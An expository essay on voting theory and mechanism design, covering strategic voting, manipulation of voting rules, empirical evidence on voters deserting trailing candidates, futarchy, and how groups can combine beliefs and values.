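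Giving people rights they can trade can also produce very different results from a vote with money. Suppose 1,000 neighbours would each pay 0.02 to stop Lewd from reading a book that is worth 6 to him. If he has a right to read it, they must offer him at least 6 to give it up, and he may still refuse. Under the pivot mechanism, they win by 20 to 6. None of them pays anything, because no single neighbour's report changes the result, and Lewd gets no compensation.

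One could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own lives. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that counting preferences about what others should have, which he called external preferences, makes a person's share depend on how much others respect or like them. But a wish to help the poor is also an external preference, and *Voting Squared* relies on such wishes to explain why quadratic voting would still allow some redistribution. Ignoring them would leave the poor with only their own money to bid. No survey or experiment can settle which preferences should count. That requires a principle that excludes the neighbours' dislike of Lewd's reading but keeps their concern for the poor, and that also handles Arrow's example, in which complaints about factory smoke and about a distant religion have the same form.

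## How much strategic voting happens, and does strategy-proofness prevent it?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by lying in at least one profile. When Ana, Ben and Chloe use plurality voting with an alphabetical tie-break, somebody could gain in 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six. In these profiles, all three have different favourites, so A wins the tie, and either the person who wants B prefers C to A or the person who wants C prefers B to A. How much this matters depends on how often lying can help in larger groups, whether voters can find the lies that would help them, and how many voters tell those lies.

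### How often a lie could work

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved that the share of such profiles cannot shrink very fast under any rule that stays well away from strategy-proofness. They measure a rule's distance from strategy-proofness by ε, the smallest fraction of profiles on which we would have to change the winner to make the rule strategy-proof. If each of n voters is equally likely to have any ranking of k options, the chance that somebody could gain by lying is at least

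ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

This shows that profitable lies do not become exponentially rare as the electorate grows. But the formula is useless as an estimate. For three voters and three options it gives less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰, though even one profile out of the 216 possible is a far larger share. Mossel and Rácz say that the bound is not tight and that they did not try to improve it. For three options, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and colleagues had already found a much better bound, proportional to ε⁶/n.

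Under plurality voting, one voter can change the result only if the top two options are within about a vote of each other. With three options and random rankings, at least one voter could get a better result by lying in about 5% of elections with a thousand voters and 0.15% of those with a million. Real elections are rarely as close as random ones, so a lone voter's chance is usually smaller still. But these estimates leave out voters who switch together. Thousands of people who support the same hopeless candidate may all switch to another candidate at once, and together they can change results that none of them could change alone.

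Even in a large group, honesty is nearly optimal only under some rules. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a criterion for markets, which requires honesty to be approximately best, once the market is large enough, for people who cannot noticeably affect prices. Suppose a town sells 100 identical market stalls to the highest bidders. If every winner pays the lowest winning bid, a trader can lower the price only if their own bid is the lowest winning one, so traders in a large market gain little from underbidding. If every winner pays their own bid, a trader who values a stall at 50 gains by bidding just above the going price of 30, however many traders there are.

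The criterion is less helpful for elections. As an electorate grows, the expected gains from lying and from voting honestly both approach zero. Someone who votes to affect the result should think about the cases in which their vote matters, where lying can gain them as much as it would in a group of three.

### Finding a useful lie

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed in 1989 that voters might be honest because a successful lie is too hard to compute. Their example, described in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), was the second-order Copeland rule, which counts each option's pairwise majority wins and breaks ties by the scores of the options each tied option beat. They showed that finding a useful lie under this rule is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Bartholdi and James Orlin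 soon proved the same for the *single transferable vote*. With one winner, this rule repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices.

These results concern the hardest cases. With three options, a voter has only five false rankings to try. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested millions of elections and found that almost all were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that this is true of any such election with up to a hundred voters and a hundred candidates, and adds that a single voter usually cannot manipulate a larger one. Mossel and Rácz proved that the chance of a successful lie also has a polynomial lower bound even if we choose the lie blindly, by picking a voter at random and shuffling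 four neighbouring options on their ballot.

The computer programs in these studies also had an advantage that few voters have, which is that they knew everyone else's ballot.

### Knowing enough to lie safely

Ben gains by voting for C if Ana votes for A and Chloe votes for C. But suppose he knows only how Ana will vote. If Chloe votes for B, Ben's honest vote elects B, his favourite, while voting for C creates a three-way tie that A wins. He needs to know both ballots to be sure that lying will not hurt him.

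Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, generalize this by measuring a rule's resistance to manipulation as the smallest number of other people's ballots that, if known, could make a lie safe. A lie is *safe* if it can help the voter and cannot hurt them, whatever the unknown ballots contain. This number is about half the electorate for plurality voting, but only about n/m when each of n people votes against one of m options, because that many ballots can be enough to show that an option has no chance.

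In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) proved an upper limit on the number of ballots a rule can require a voter to know before they can manipulate it safely. The limit is half the electorate, rounded up, for any rule that uses only first choices, treats all voters alike, respects unanimity and keeps the same winner when a voter switches to it. The median rule reaches this limit with an odd number of voters, even if preferences are not single-peaked. Phantom votes can lower the number of ballots a voter must know, which is one more than the number of phantoms at whichever end of the line has fewer. If Ana, Ben and Chloe put their two free phantoms at 6 and 7 hectares, knowing one ballot could be enough. With one phantom at each end, which gives the ordinary median, a voter must know two.

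Yoshimura also shows that a voting rule with few manipulable profiles can be easy to manipulate safely. Suppose a club keeps its present rules unless every member names the same alternative. When there are more voters than options, this method has the fewest manipulable profiles of any voting rule that uses only first choices, treats all voters alike and lets every option win sometimes. But if a member who wants A learns that a colleague will name B, she knows that A cannot win. If she prefers B to the present rules, she can name B without risk, and doing so might get B adopted.

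The measure is a poor guide to how people will behave, because it counts the smallest risk as a complete deterrent. Hartman and colleagues point out that a group could eliminate every safe lie by usually using plurality voting but, with some small probability, adopting a random voter's first choice instead. If that probability is 1% and Ben knows the other two ballots, lying loses him 0.02 on average, because the group might draw his ballot and adopt C instead of B, but it gains him 3.96. He would have to be extraordinarily cautious to stay honest. The measure has a similar problem with auctions. If the winner pays 99% of their own bid plus 1% of the second-highest, a bidder must know every other bid before a lie is safe, but still has nearly as much reason to bid low as when the winner pays the full bid.

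Voters also do not need to know how any particular person will vote, since a few polls can make it almost certain that a candidate will come third. Voters who are less sure can help their side in other ways, such as bringing like-minded neighbours to the polls. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) compares the value of a lie with the value of these extra votes. For Ben, one neighbour with the same ranking would be worth more than the lie, because B would then win with two votes.

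### Voters who desert their favourite

Strategic voting is hard to measure because a ballot does not show what the voter really wanted. In *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, Spenkuch (2013) addressed this problem using the German elections of 2005 and 2009, in which each person cast two votes. One was for a local candidate, and whoever had the most votes won the district. The other was for a party list and largely determined each party's share of seats in parliament, so most people had good reason to vote for the party they preferred.

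Spenkuch compared candidate and party votes across precincts in the same district, looking at candidates with no realistic chance of winning. For each extra percentage point their party received, a candidate's share should rise by one point if everyone voted sincerely and not at all if everyone voted strategically. It rose by about 0.65 points, which implies that about 35% of voters deserted a favourite who could not win. Other ways of deciding which candidates had a chance gave estimates between 28% and 41%.

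Two findings suggest these voters were strategic. They were about three times as likely to desert their candidate when one from an allied party was still in the race. Candidates in second place also kept their supporters even when they were far behind. People who like backing a winner would have abandoned them, but strategic voters would not, because any tie for first would almost certainly involve the runner-up. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner. Many of these changes cancelled out nationally, so the effect on each party's seat total was modest.

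The 35% applies only to people whose favourite had no chance. If they were a fifth of the electorate, strategic voting would change 7% of ballots. Estimates differ widely partly because they count different groups of voters. Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated from a model of Japanese elections that 63% to 85% of voters were strategic, but that figure includes people whose best strategy was to vote for their favourite. Surveys usually give very low estimates, and their design can change the result by a factor of seven. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* estimates a lower bound of 9% from a German by-election in which a party could gain a seat by getting fewer votes.

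Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, reports that the main patterns in the German data are explained neither by a model of purely strategic voters nor by one of people who enjoy supporting their favourite. The paper also reports that voters do not fall neatly into two types, so it would be a mistake to think of a fixed third of Germans as strategists.

The voting rule affects how many people desert a trailing candidate they prefer. In Brazil, large cities hold a runoff for mayor if nobody wins a majority, and smaller ones use plurality voting. Thomas Fujiwara compared cities just above and just below the legal size threshold and found that third-placed candidates lost more of their support under plurality.

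### Do ranked ballots help?

Reformers often recommend the single-winner form of the transferable vote, also called *instant-runoff voting*, because a vote for a hopeless candidate passes to the voter's next choice. Suppose a hundred people have these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | A | B | C |
| 12 | B | A | C |
| 17 | B | C | A |
| 34 | C | B | A |

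Under plurality voting, A wins with 37 votes. If four of the 17 voters in the third row switch from B to C, C wins by 38 to 37. They only need to know that B is in third place. Each switch puts B further behind, which gives the others more reason to switch too.

Under instant-runoff voting, the count eliminates B first, and C beats A by 51 to 49. A's supporters now have a reason to lie, because if five of them put B first, the count eliminates A instead, and B beats C by 66 to 34. But these five have to abandon A, who has the most first-place votes, because they expect A to lose the final round. If two of B's supporters had preferred A to C instead, A would have won if everyone had voted honestly, and the lie would have made A lose.

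Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, compare the two rules when voters are uncertain about the result and other voters may be strategic too. Earlier comparisons often left out one or both of these conditions. Eggers and Nowacki find that instant-runoff voting gives people less incentive to vote strategically. Their comparison measures what voters could gain, so we can't infer from it how many would actually lie.

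### Lying when honesty is best

A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to lie, but people may lie anyway. In 2000, Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac reported laboratory tests of the pivot mechanism in which participants gave their true values less than half the time. They did not believe the mechanism "warrants further practical consideration". Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori also found honest reports less than half the time.

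Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offer the explanation that, in any given situation, some false reports do as well as the honest one. In the running example, Chloe values A at 5, B at 0 and C at 7. As long as she reports less than 7 for A, 0 for B and less than 12 for C, B wins and she pays nothing. She could keep exaggerating within these limits without losing anything, and so never learn that honesty is best.

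Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested this idea in 2006. They compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, a pivot mechanism with many bad equilibria and another whose only equilibrium was good. Participants were honest significantly more often under the second, so people seem to learn to be honest more easily when lying visibly lowers their payoff.

The lies can also make the pivot mechanism's charges hard to justify. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* compared it with voluntary contributions to a public project, in groups whose members knew one another's payoffs. The decisions did not differ significantly in efficiency, but participants kept more of the gains under voluntary contributions. Collusion, though, was less of a problem than the theory might suggest. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025), one subgroup had a simple way to collude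 and everyone was told the others' preferences, but there was little collusion unless members could talk to each other.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever someone considers departing from honesty, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of staying honest. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Ana. A sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid fails this standard, because an honest bid of 10 might win her nothing, while a bid of 12 might get her the painting for 1. She has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids to see that 12 is never better. An auction where the price rises until one bidder is left meets the standard. Ana just stays in until the price reaches 10, because leaving earlier gets her nothing and staying longer can't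 get her the painting for less than 10. Li found in experiments that people made fewer mistakes in the rising auction, although the two are equivalent in standard theory.

Li's standard is too strict to be a general test of whether people will understand a rule. Even a majority vote between A and B, which few people would find confusing, fails it. If Ana prefers A and votes for it, B may still win, and if she votes for B, A may still win. The standard is more useful for mechanisms with payments, where the experiments show that confusion is common.

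### Does strategic voting do any harm?

Strategic voting can make a result better or worse. Ben's lie under plurality voting lowered the total value, but Ana's lie in pairwise voting raised it from 11 to 16 by making B win instead of C. Among the hundred voters, the lie under instant-runoff voting elected B, whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

Too little strategic voting can also be a problem. In French runoffs, a third candidate sometimes qualifies along with the top two. In about a fifth of these races, the third candidate's presence causes the ideologically closer of the top two to lose, because many people vote for the third candidate anyway.

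Desertion can even convey some information about how much people care. Ben values B at 10, C at 4 and A at nothing. If we ignore ties between B and C, he should desert B when a tie between A and C is more than 2.5 times as likely as one between A and B. If he valued C at 9, the threshold would be about 1.1 times. People who like their second choice almost as much as their first therefore desert more readily, which fits the German finding about allied parties. But desertion, like a ballot that gives every voter equal credits, cannot show whether Ben has more at stake than Ana.

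Strategic voting can favour people who understand the system, and this unfairness seems to me a stronger objection to it than lost welfare. The German evidence on who votes strategically is mixed. Spenkuch estimated that voters under 30 were 24 percentage points less likely to do so, though the estimate is imprecise. But sincere voting was more common in richer municipalities, so there is no sign that the rich were exploiting the system.

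The unfairness was clearer in Boston's old method of assigning children to public schools. Each school first admitted children whose families had listed it first, so a family that honestly put a very popular school first could miss out there and then find its second choice full. Hartman and colleagues show that under this method, knowing two other families' reports can be enough for a family to lie safely. Some Boston parents met to share advice on which schools to list, while others listed their true favourites and lost places as a result. In 2005 the city switched to a method that is strategy-proof for families, so officials could honestly advise every parent to list schools in their true order.

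## Can disputes about facts be settled separately from disputes about values?

A person's ranking of policies depends both on what they want and on what they expect each policy to do. Suppose Ana wants an orchard on the shared land because she thinks it will earn money, and Ben opposes it because he thinks frost will kill the trees. Both want the income, so they disagree only about whether the trees will survive, which is an odd question to settle by voting.

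Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which people vote on goals and speculators bet on which policies would achieve them.

### How futarchy would work

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. They might start with GDP and add things like leisure, lifespan and the environment.
2. Someone proposes a policy. Traders bet on what welfare will be if the policy becomes law and, in a separate market, on what it will be otherwise.
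3. If the price in the first market is clearly higher for long enough, the policy becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels the trades in the market whose condition did not come true.
5. Official agencies later measure welfare, and the remaining bets pay out.

Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and a trader expects it to be 70 if the policy becomes law. In the first market, the trader can pay 60 for an asset that pays out the measured welfare. If r is the chance that the policy becomes law, the expected profit is r × (70 − 60). The trader should therefore buy at any price below 70, however likely the policy is. Trading should move the price towards what traders expect welfare to be if the policy becomes law.

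Hanson's main evidence is that betting markets forecast well. They beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But none of those markets' prices determined a decision.

A large bet in a betting market shows that someone is confident, whereas a large payment in quadratic voting shows that they care a lot. If rich people bet on a policy just because they want it, others can profit by betting against them. Hanson argues that this attracts better-informed traders, who correct the price.

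### Voting on the measure

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe could judge the use of their land by income, health or wildlife. If their rankings of these measures conflict in the same way as their rankings of A, B and C, majority voting again produces a circle. Arrow's theorem applies to ranking measures as well as policies, and Gibbard's applies to any mechanism for choosing a measure.

Good forecasts may make the vote harder to settle. If everyone knows that the markets would choose A under the income measure, B under the health measure and C under the wildlife measure, a vote on the measure is in effect a vote on A, B and C. Hanson accepts that democratic votes can cycle, and that futarchy might worsen the cycling by informing voters better. He suggests relying on stable institutions, such as a large legislature whose members have staggered terms. He would also have courts strike down measures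 written to favor a particular policy, for instance by adding a large bonus if a certain road exists.

The problem is milder if the group only has to choose how much weight to give wildlife relative to income. Preferences about a single weight may well be single-peaked, and choosing the median of the weights members report would then be strategy-proof. With three components, the group must choose two weights, and majorities can cycle as they did over the site of the well.

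Defining the measure also requires the group to compare people's gains. One of Hanson's suggestions is to add up the square roots of different groups' incomes, which gives an extra dollar more weight if it goes to a poorer group. The measure could include a large penalty for each violation of basic rights, but a big enough gain in income would outweigh the penalty. Hanson would therefore also let courts reject policies that violate constitutional rights.

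### Agreement for opposite reasons

A deeper obstacle remains even if the group agrees on how to weigh everyone's gains. Suppose a new road would bring customers to either Ana's café or Ben's, depending on which way most drivers travel. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that they will pass her café, and Ben thinks the chance is only 10%.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if drivers pass Ana's café | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
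| Gain if drivers pass Ben's café | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Gain each person expects | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

Ana and Ben each expect a payoff of 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.1, so both want the road. Yet their total payoff is −1 whichever way the drivers go. If the group measured welfare by this total, futarchy would reject the road whatever speculators thought about traffic, against the wishes of everyone affected.

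Changing the weights helps only if the group favours the same person's beliefs and interests. Let p be the probability the group gives to Ana's event, and w the weight it gives to her payoffs, with 1 − w for Ben's. Consider any policy from which the person whose event happens gains g and the other loses L. The group's expected gain is

qg − (1 − q)L, where q = pw + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Ana and Ben both want such a policy whenever L is less than nine times g. To agree with them every time, the group needs q to be at least 0.9. If p lies between their two estimates, the group can achieve this only by adopting Ana's estimate and ignoring Ben's payoffs, or by adopting Ben's estimate and ignoring Ana's payoffs.

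Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose a policy when everyone prefers another. They proved that, under these conditions, the group's beliefs must be those of a single member.

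In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993, journal version 1995), Mongin instead assumed that the group maximizes expected utility, as its members do, and respects their unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group has to copy either one person's beliefs or one person's values. If the group must also side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, there is generally no group preference that meets all the conditions. Exceptions include groups whose members all have the same beliefs, the case Harsanyi's theorem covers.

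### Should the group respect such agreement?

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that a group does not have to respect agreement of this kind. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls their unanimity *spurious* because they agree on the bridge but not on the reasons for it. An observer could not consistently adopt everyone's reasons, because those reasons contradict each other.

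Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so they cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, though they do not argue that anyone should stop it.

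The road is essentially a bet too. Ana and Ben each stake 2 at even odds and give up 0.5 whatever the outcome. If these amounts are money, they could bet directly with each other instead and each expect to gain 1.6, so their wish to bet is a poor reason to build the road.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the unanimity condition. They call a policy a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Under their condition, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is. The condition does not apply to the road, because Ana and Ben disagree about the traffic.

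The condition allows society to average beliefs and values separately. It holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 50% chance. They are then all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it does not. The condition requires society to be indifferent too, so society must also give the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this result to events on which people disagree.

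The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could trust Ana's forecasts more than Ben's while counting their interests equally. The condition does not determine the weights, and without further requirements it allows dictatorship or negative weights. If the group weights Ana's and Ben's interests equally, it rejects the road.

### When people share a mistake

Averaging can still go wrong when people have different information. Mongin's example uses an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The question is whether they have drawn an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even.

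Suppose both drew white. Ana thinks Ben probably drew black, so she puts the chance of an even number at 10%, and Ben does the same. Any average of their estimates is also 10%. But each would have given a high estimate after drawing black, so anyone who hears both estimates can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) reports that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem *complementary ignorance*, and points out that the weakened unanimity condition does not avoid it.

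A public market can do better than an average here. Before either trades, the price should imply an 82% chance of an even number. If Ana trades honestly, she pushes it down to 10%. Ben infers from this that she drew white, and since he did too, he pushes it up to 100%.

Robert Aumann's 1976 work implies that people who start with the same beliefs and keep sharing their estimates should eventually agree. The disagreement about the road would then disappear, and so would the unanimous support. Two people who still disagree after a full discussion must have started from different beliefs or reasoned differently, and no exchange of information is guaranteed to make them agree.

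Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben, at 90% and 10%, learn something that is nine times as likely if drivers will pass Ana's café as if they won't. By Bayes' rule, Ana moves to about 99% and Ben to 50%, so their new average is about 74%. If they had instead updated their old average of 50%, they would have reached 90%.

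Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory and change by Bayesian updating must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically, given continuity and a minimal form of unanimity. Here the geometric method multiplies the two people's odds and takes the square root. Ana's odds of 9 to 1 and Ben's of 1 to 9 combine to even odds. The evidence changes their odds to 81 to 1 and 1 to 1, which combine to 9 to 1, or 90%. Updating the combined even odds on the same evidence also gives 9 to 1, so the group reaches the same belief whether it combines before or after the evidence. But the weakened unanimity condition permits only linear averages of beliefs, so a group that uses the geometric method will sometimes violate it.

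Mongin goes further and rejects spurious unanimity even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, and sentimentalists have the opposite view. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. The case against respecting their agreement is weaker than in the duel, because nobody is mistaken and everyone gets a result they prefer. Political compromises often have this form, and a group that refused to count such agreement would have to choose one side's reasons over the other's.

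### When prices mislead

Separating facts from values also requires markets that estimate what a policy would cause. A conditional price reflects what traders expect in cases where the group adopts the policy, which may differ from the policy's effects.

Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier. Traders think severe and mild flooding are equally likely, and expect these levels of welfare:

| | No barrier | Barrier |
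|---|---|---|
| Severe flooding | 40 | 60 |
| Mild flooding | 80 | 75 |

Officials have a private forecast and will build the barrier only if it shows severe flooding. Building is then a sign of bad weather, so welfare should trade at 60 if the town builds and 80 if it does not. These prices make doing nothing look better, but average welfare would be 67.5 if the town always built and 60 if it never did.

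Hanson recognizes this problem and proposes two remedies. One is to let the officials trade, so that prices reflect their forecast. The other is to let the market make the decision instead of advising the officials. Traders without the forecast would then price welfare at 67.5 with the barrier and 60 without it, and the town would build. The decision must also be made within a short, fixed period. Otherwise traders must worry that the town will build later, in response to news they have not yet heard.

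### Steering the decision

Giving the market control creates a different problem, because traders can profit by changing which policy the group adopts. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that even a trader who doesn't care about the policy may have this incentive. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market.

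| | Market's estimate | Expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar makes a profit | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind makes a profit | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The market pays people for making its estimates more accurate, but only for the investment the company chooses. Under the scoring rule in the example, someone who corrects an estimate by d expects to earn 2d². If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the estimate for wind. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar. The expert then expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the estimate for solar, while the company gets the worse investment.

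The lie is risky for the first expert if others can still trade. Someone could move wind back from zero to 2/5, which would make the company choose wind. That trader would expect to earn 0.32 at the first expert's expense. The danger of manipulation is therefore greatest just before trading closes. Hanson's requirement that a price difference persist, perhaps for two weeks, should make manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

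Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can fully remove the incentive to misreport forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their result holds at least for traders who consider each forecast separately. For example, a trader who knows that a company will never choose solar has no reason to forecast solar's prospects accurately, because nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

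The remedy is to choose at random and pay more for forecasts about unlikely choices. Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It divides the payment for each forecast by the probability of the option it chooses, so choosing the less likely option multiplies the payment by 20. The expert can now expect 2/9 for an honest forecast about solar even though the company will probably choose wind. On average, the expert earns the same as in two separate markets that both pay out, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision.

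The drawback is that the company must sometimes take the option it believes is worse. It can do so less often, but only by increasing the payments. If it chooses the worse option 1% of the time, it must multiply payments for that option by 100. The company also has to follow through when the draw selects the worse option, since traders who expect it to back out have no reason to be accurate. This may be tolerable for small investments, but few voters would accept a lottery that occasionally imposes a policy almost everyone expects to be disastrous.

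If there is only one expert, the company can more simply ask for a recommendation and pay the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the more profitable option, and the company does not need to randomize. But this gives up the main advantage of a market, which is combining many people's information.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how people can trade assets in a decision market instead of submitting forecasts for scoring, which removes one practical obstacle. Expected payoffs are the same as under the scoring method, although actual payoffs may differ.

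### Use so far

According to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), blockchain organizations that govern themselves through online votes are very interested in futarchy, and projects such as Butter have built working versions. The paper warns that a handful of people may determine the details of a market and the values built into it, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. The problem of choosing the measure therefore remains, and few members may be paying attention.

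These projects show that an organization can run such a market, but not that it leads to better decisions than a vote would. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still says that using markets to make real decisions is generally hard. It also considers markets that pay out without anyone measuring the outcome, which would be useful for things people value but cannot easily measure. It concludes that traders in these markets have reason to be honest only if they start from the same beliefs, which rules out many of the disputes a group would most want to settle.

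Individual successes are weak evidence because nobody observes what the rejected policy would have done. A better test would be to assign many similar decisions, such as small grants, at random to either a market or a vote, and compare the results using a measure the members had accepted in advance.
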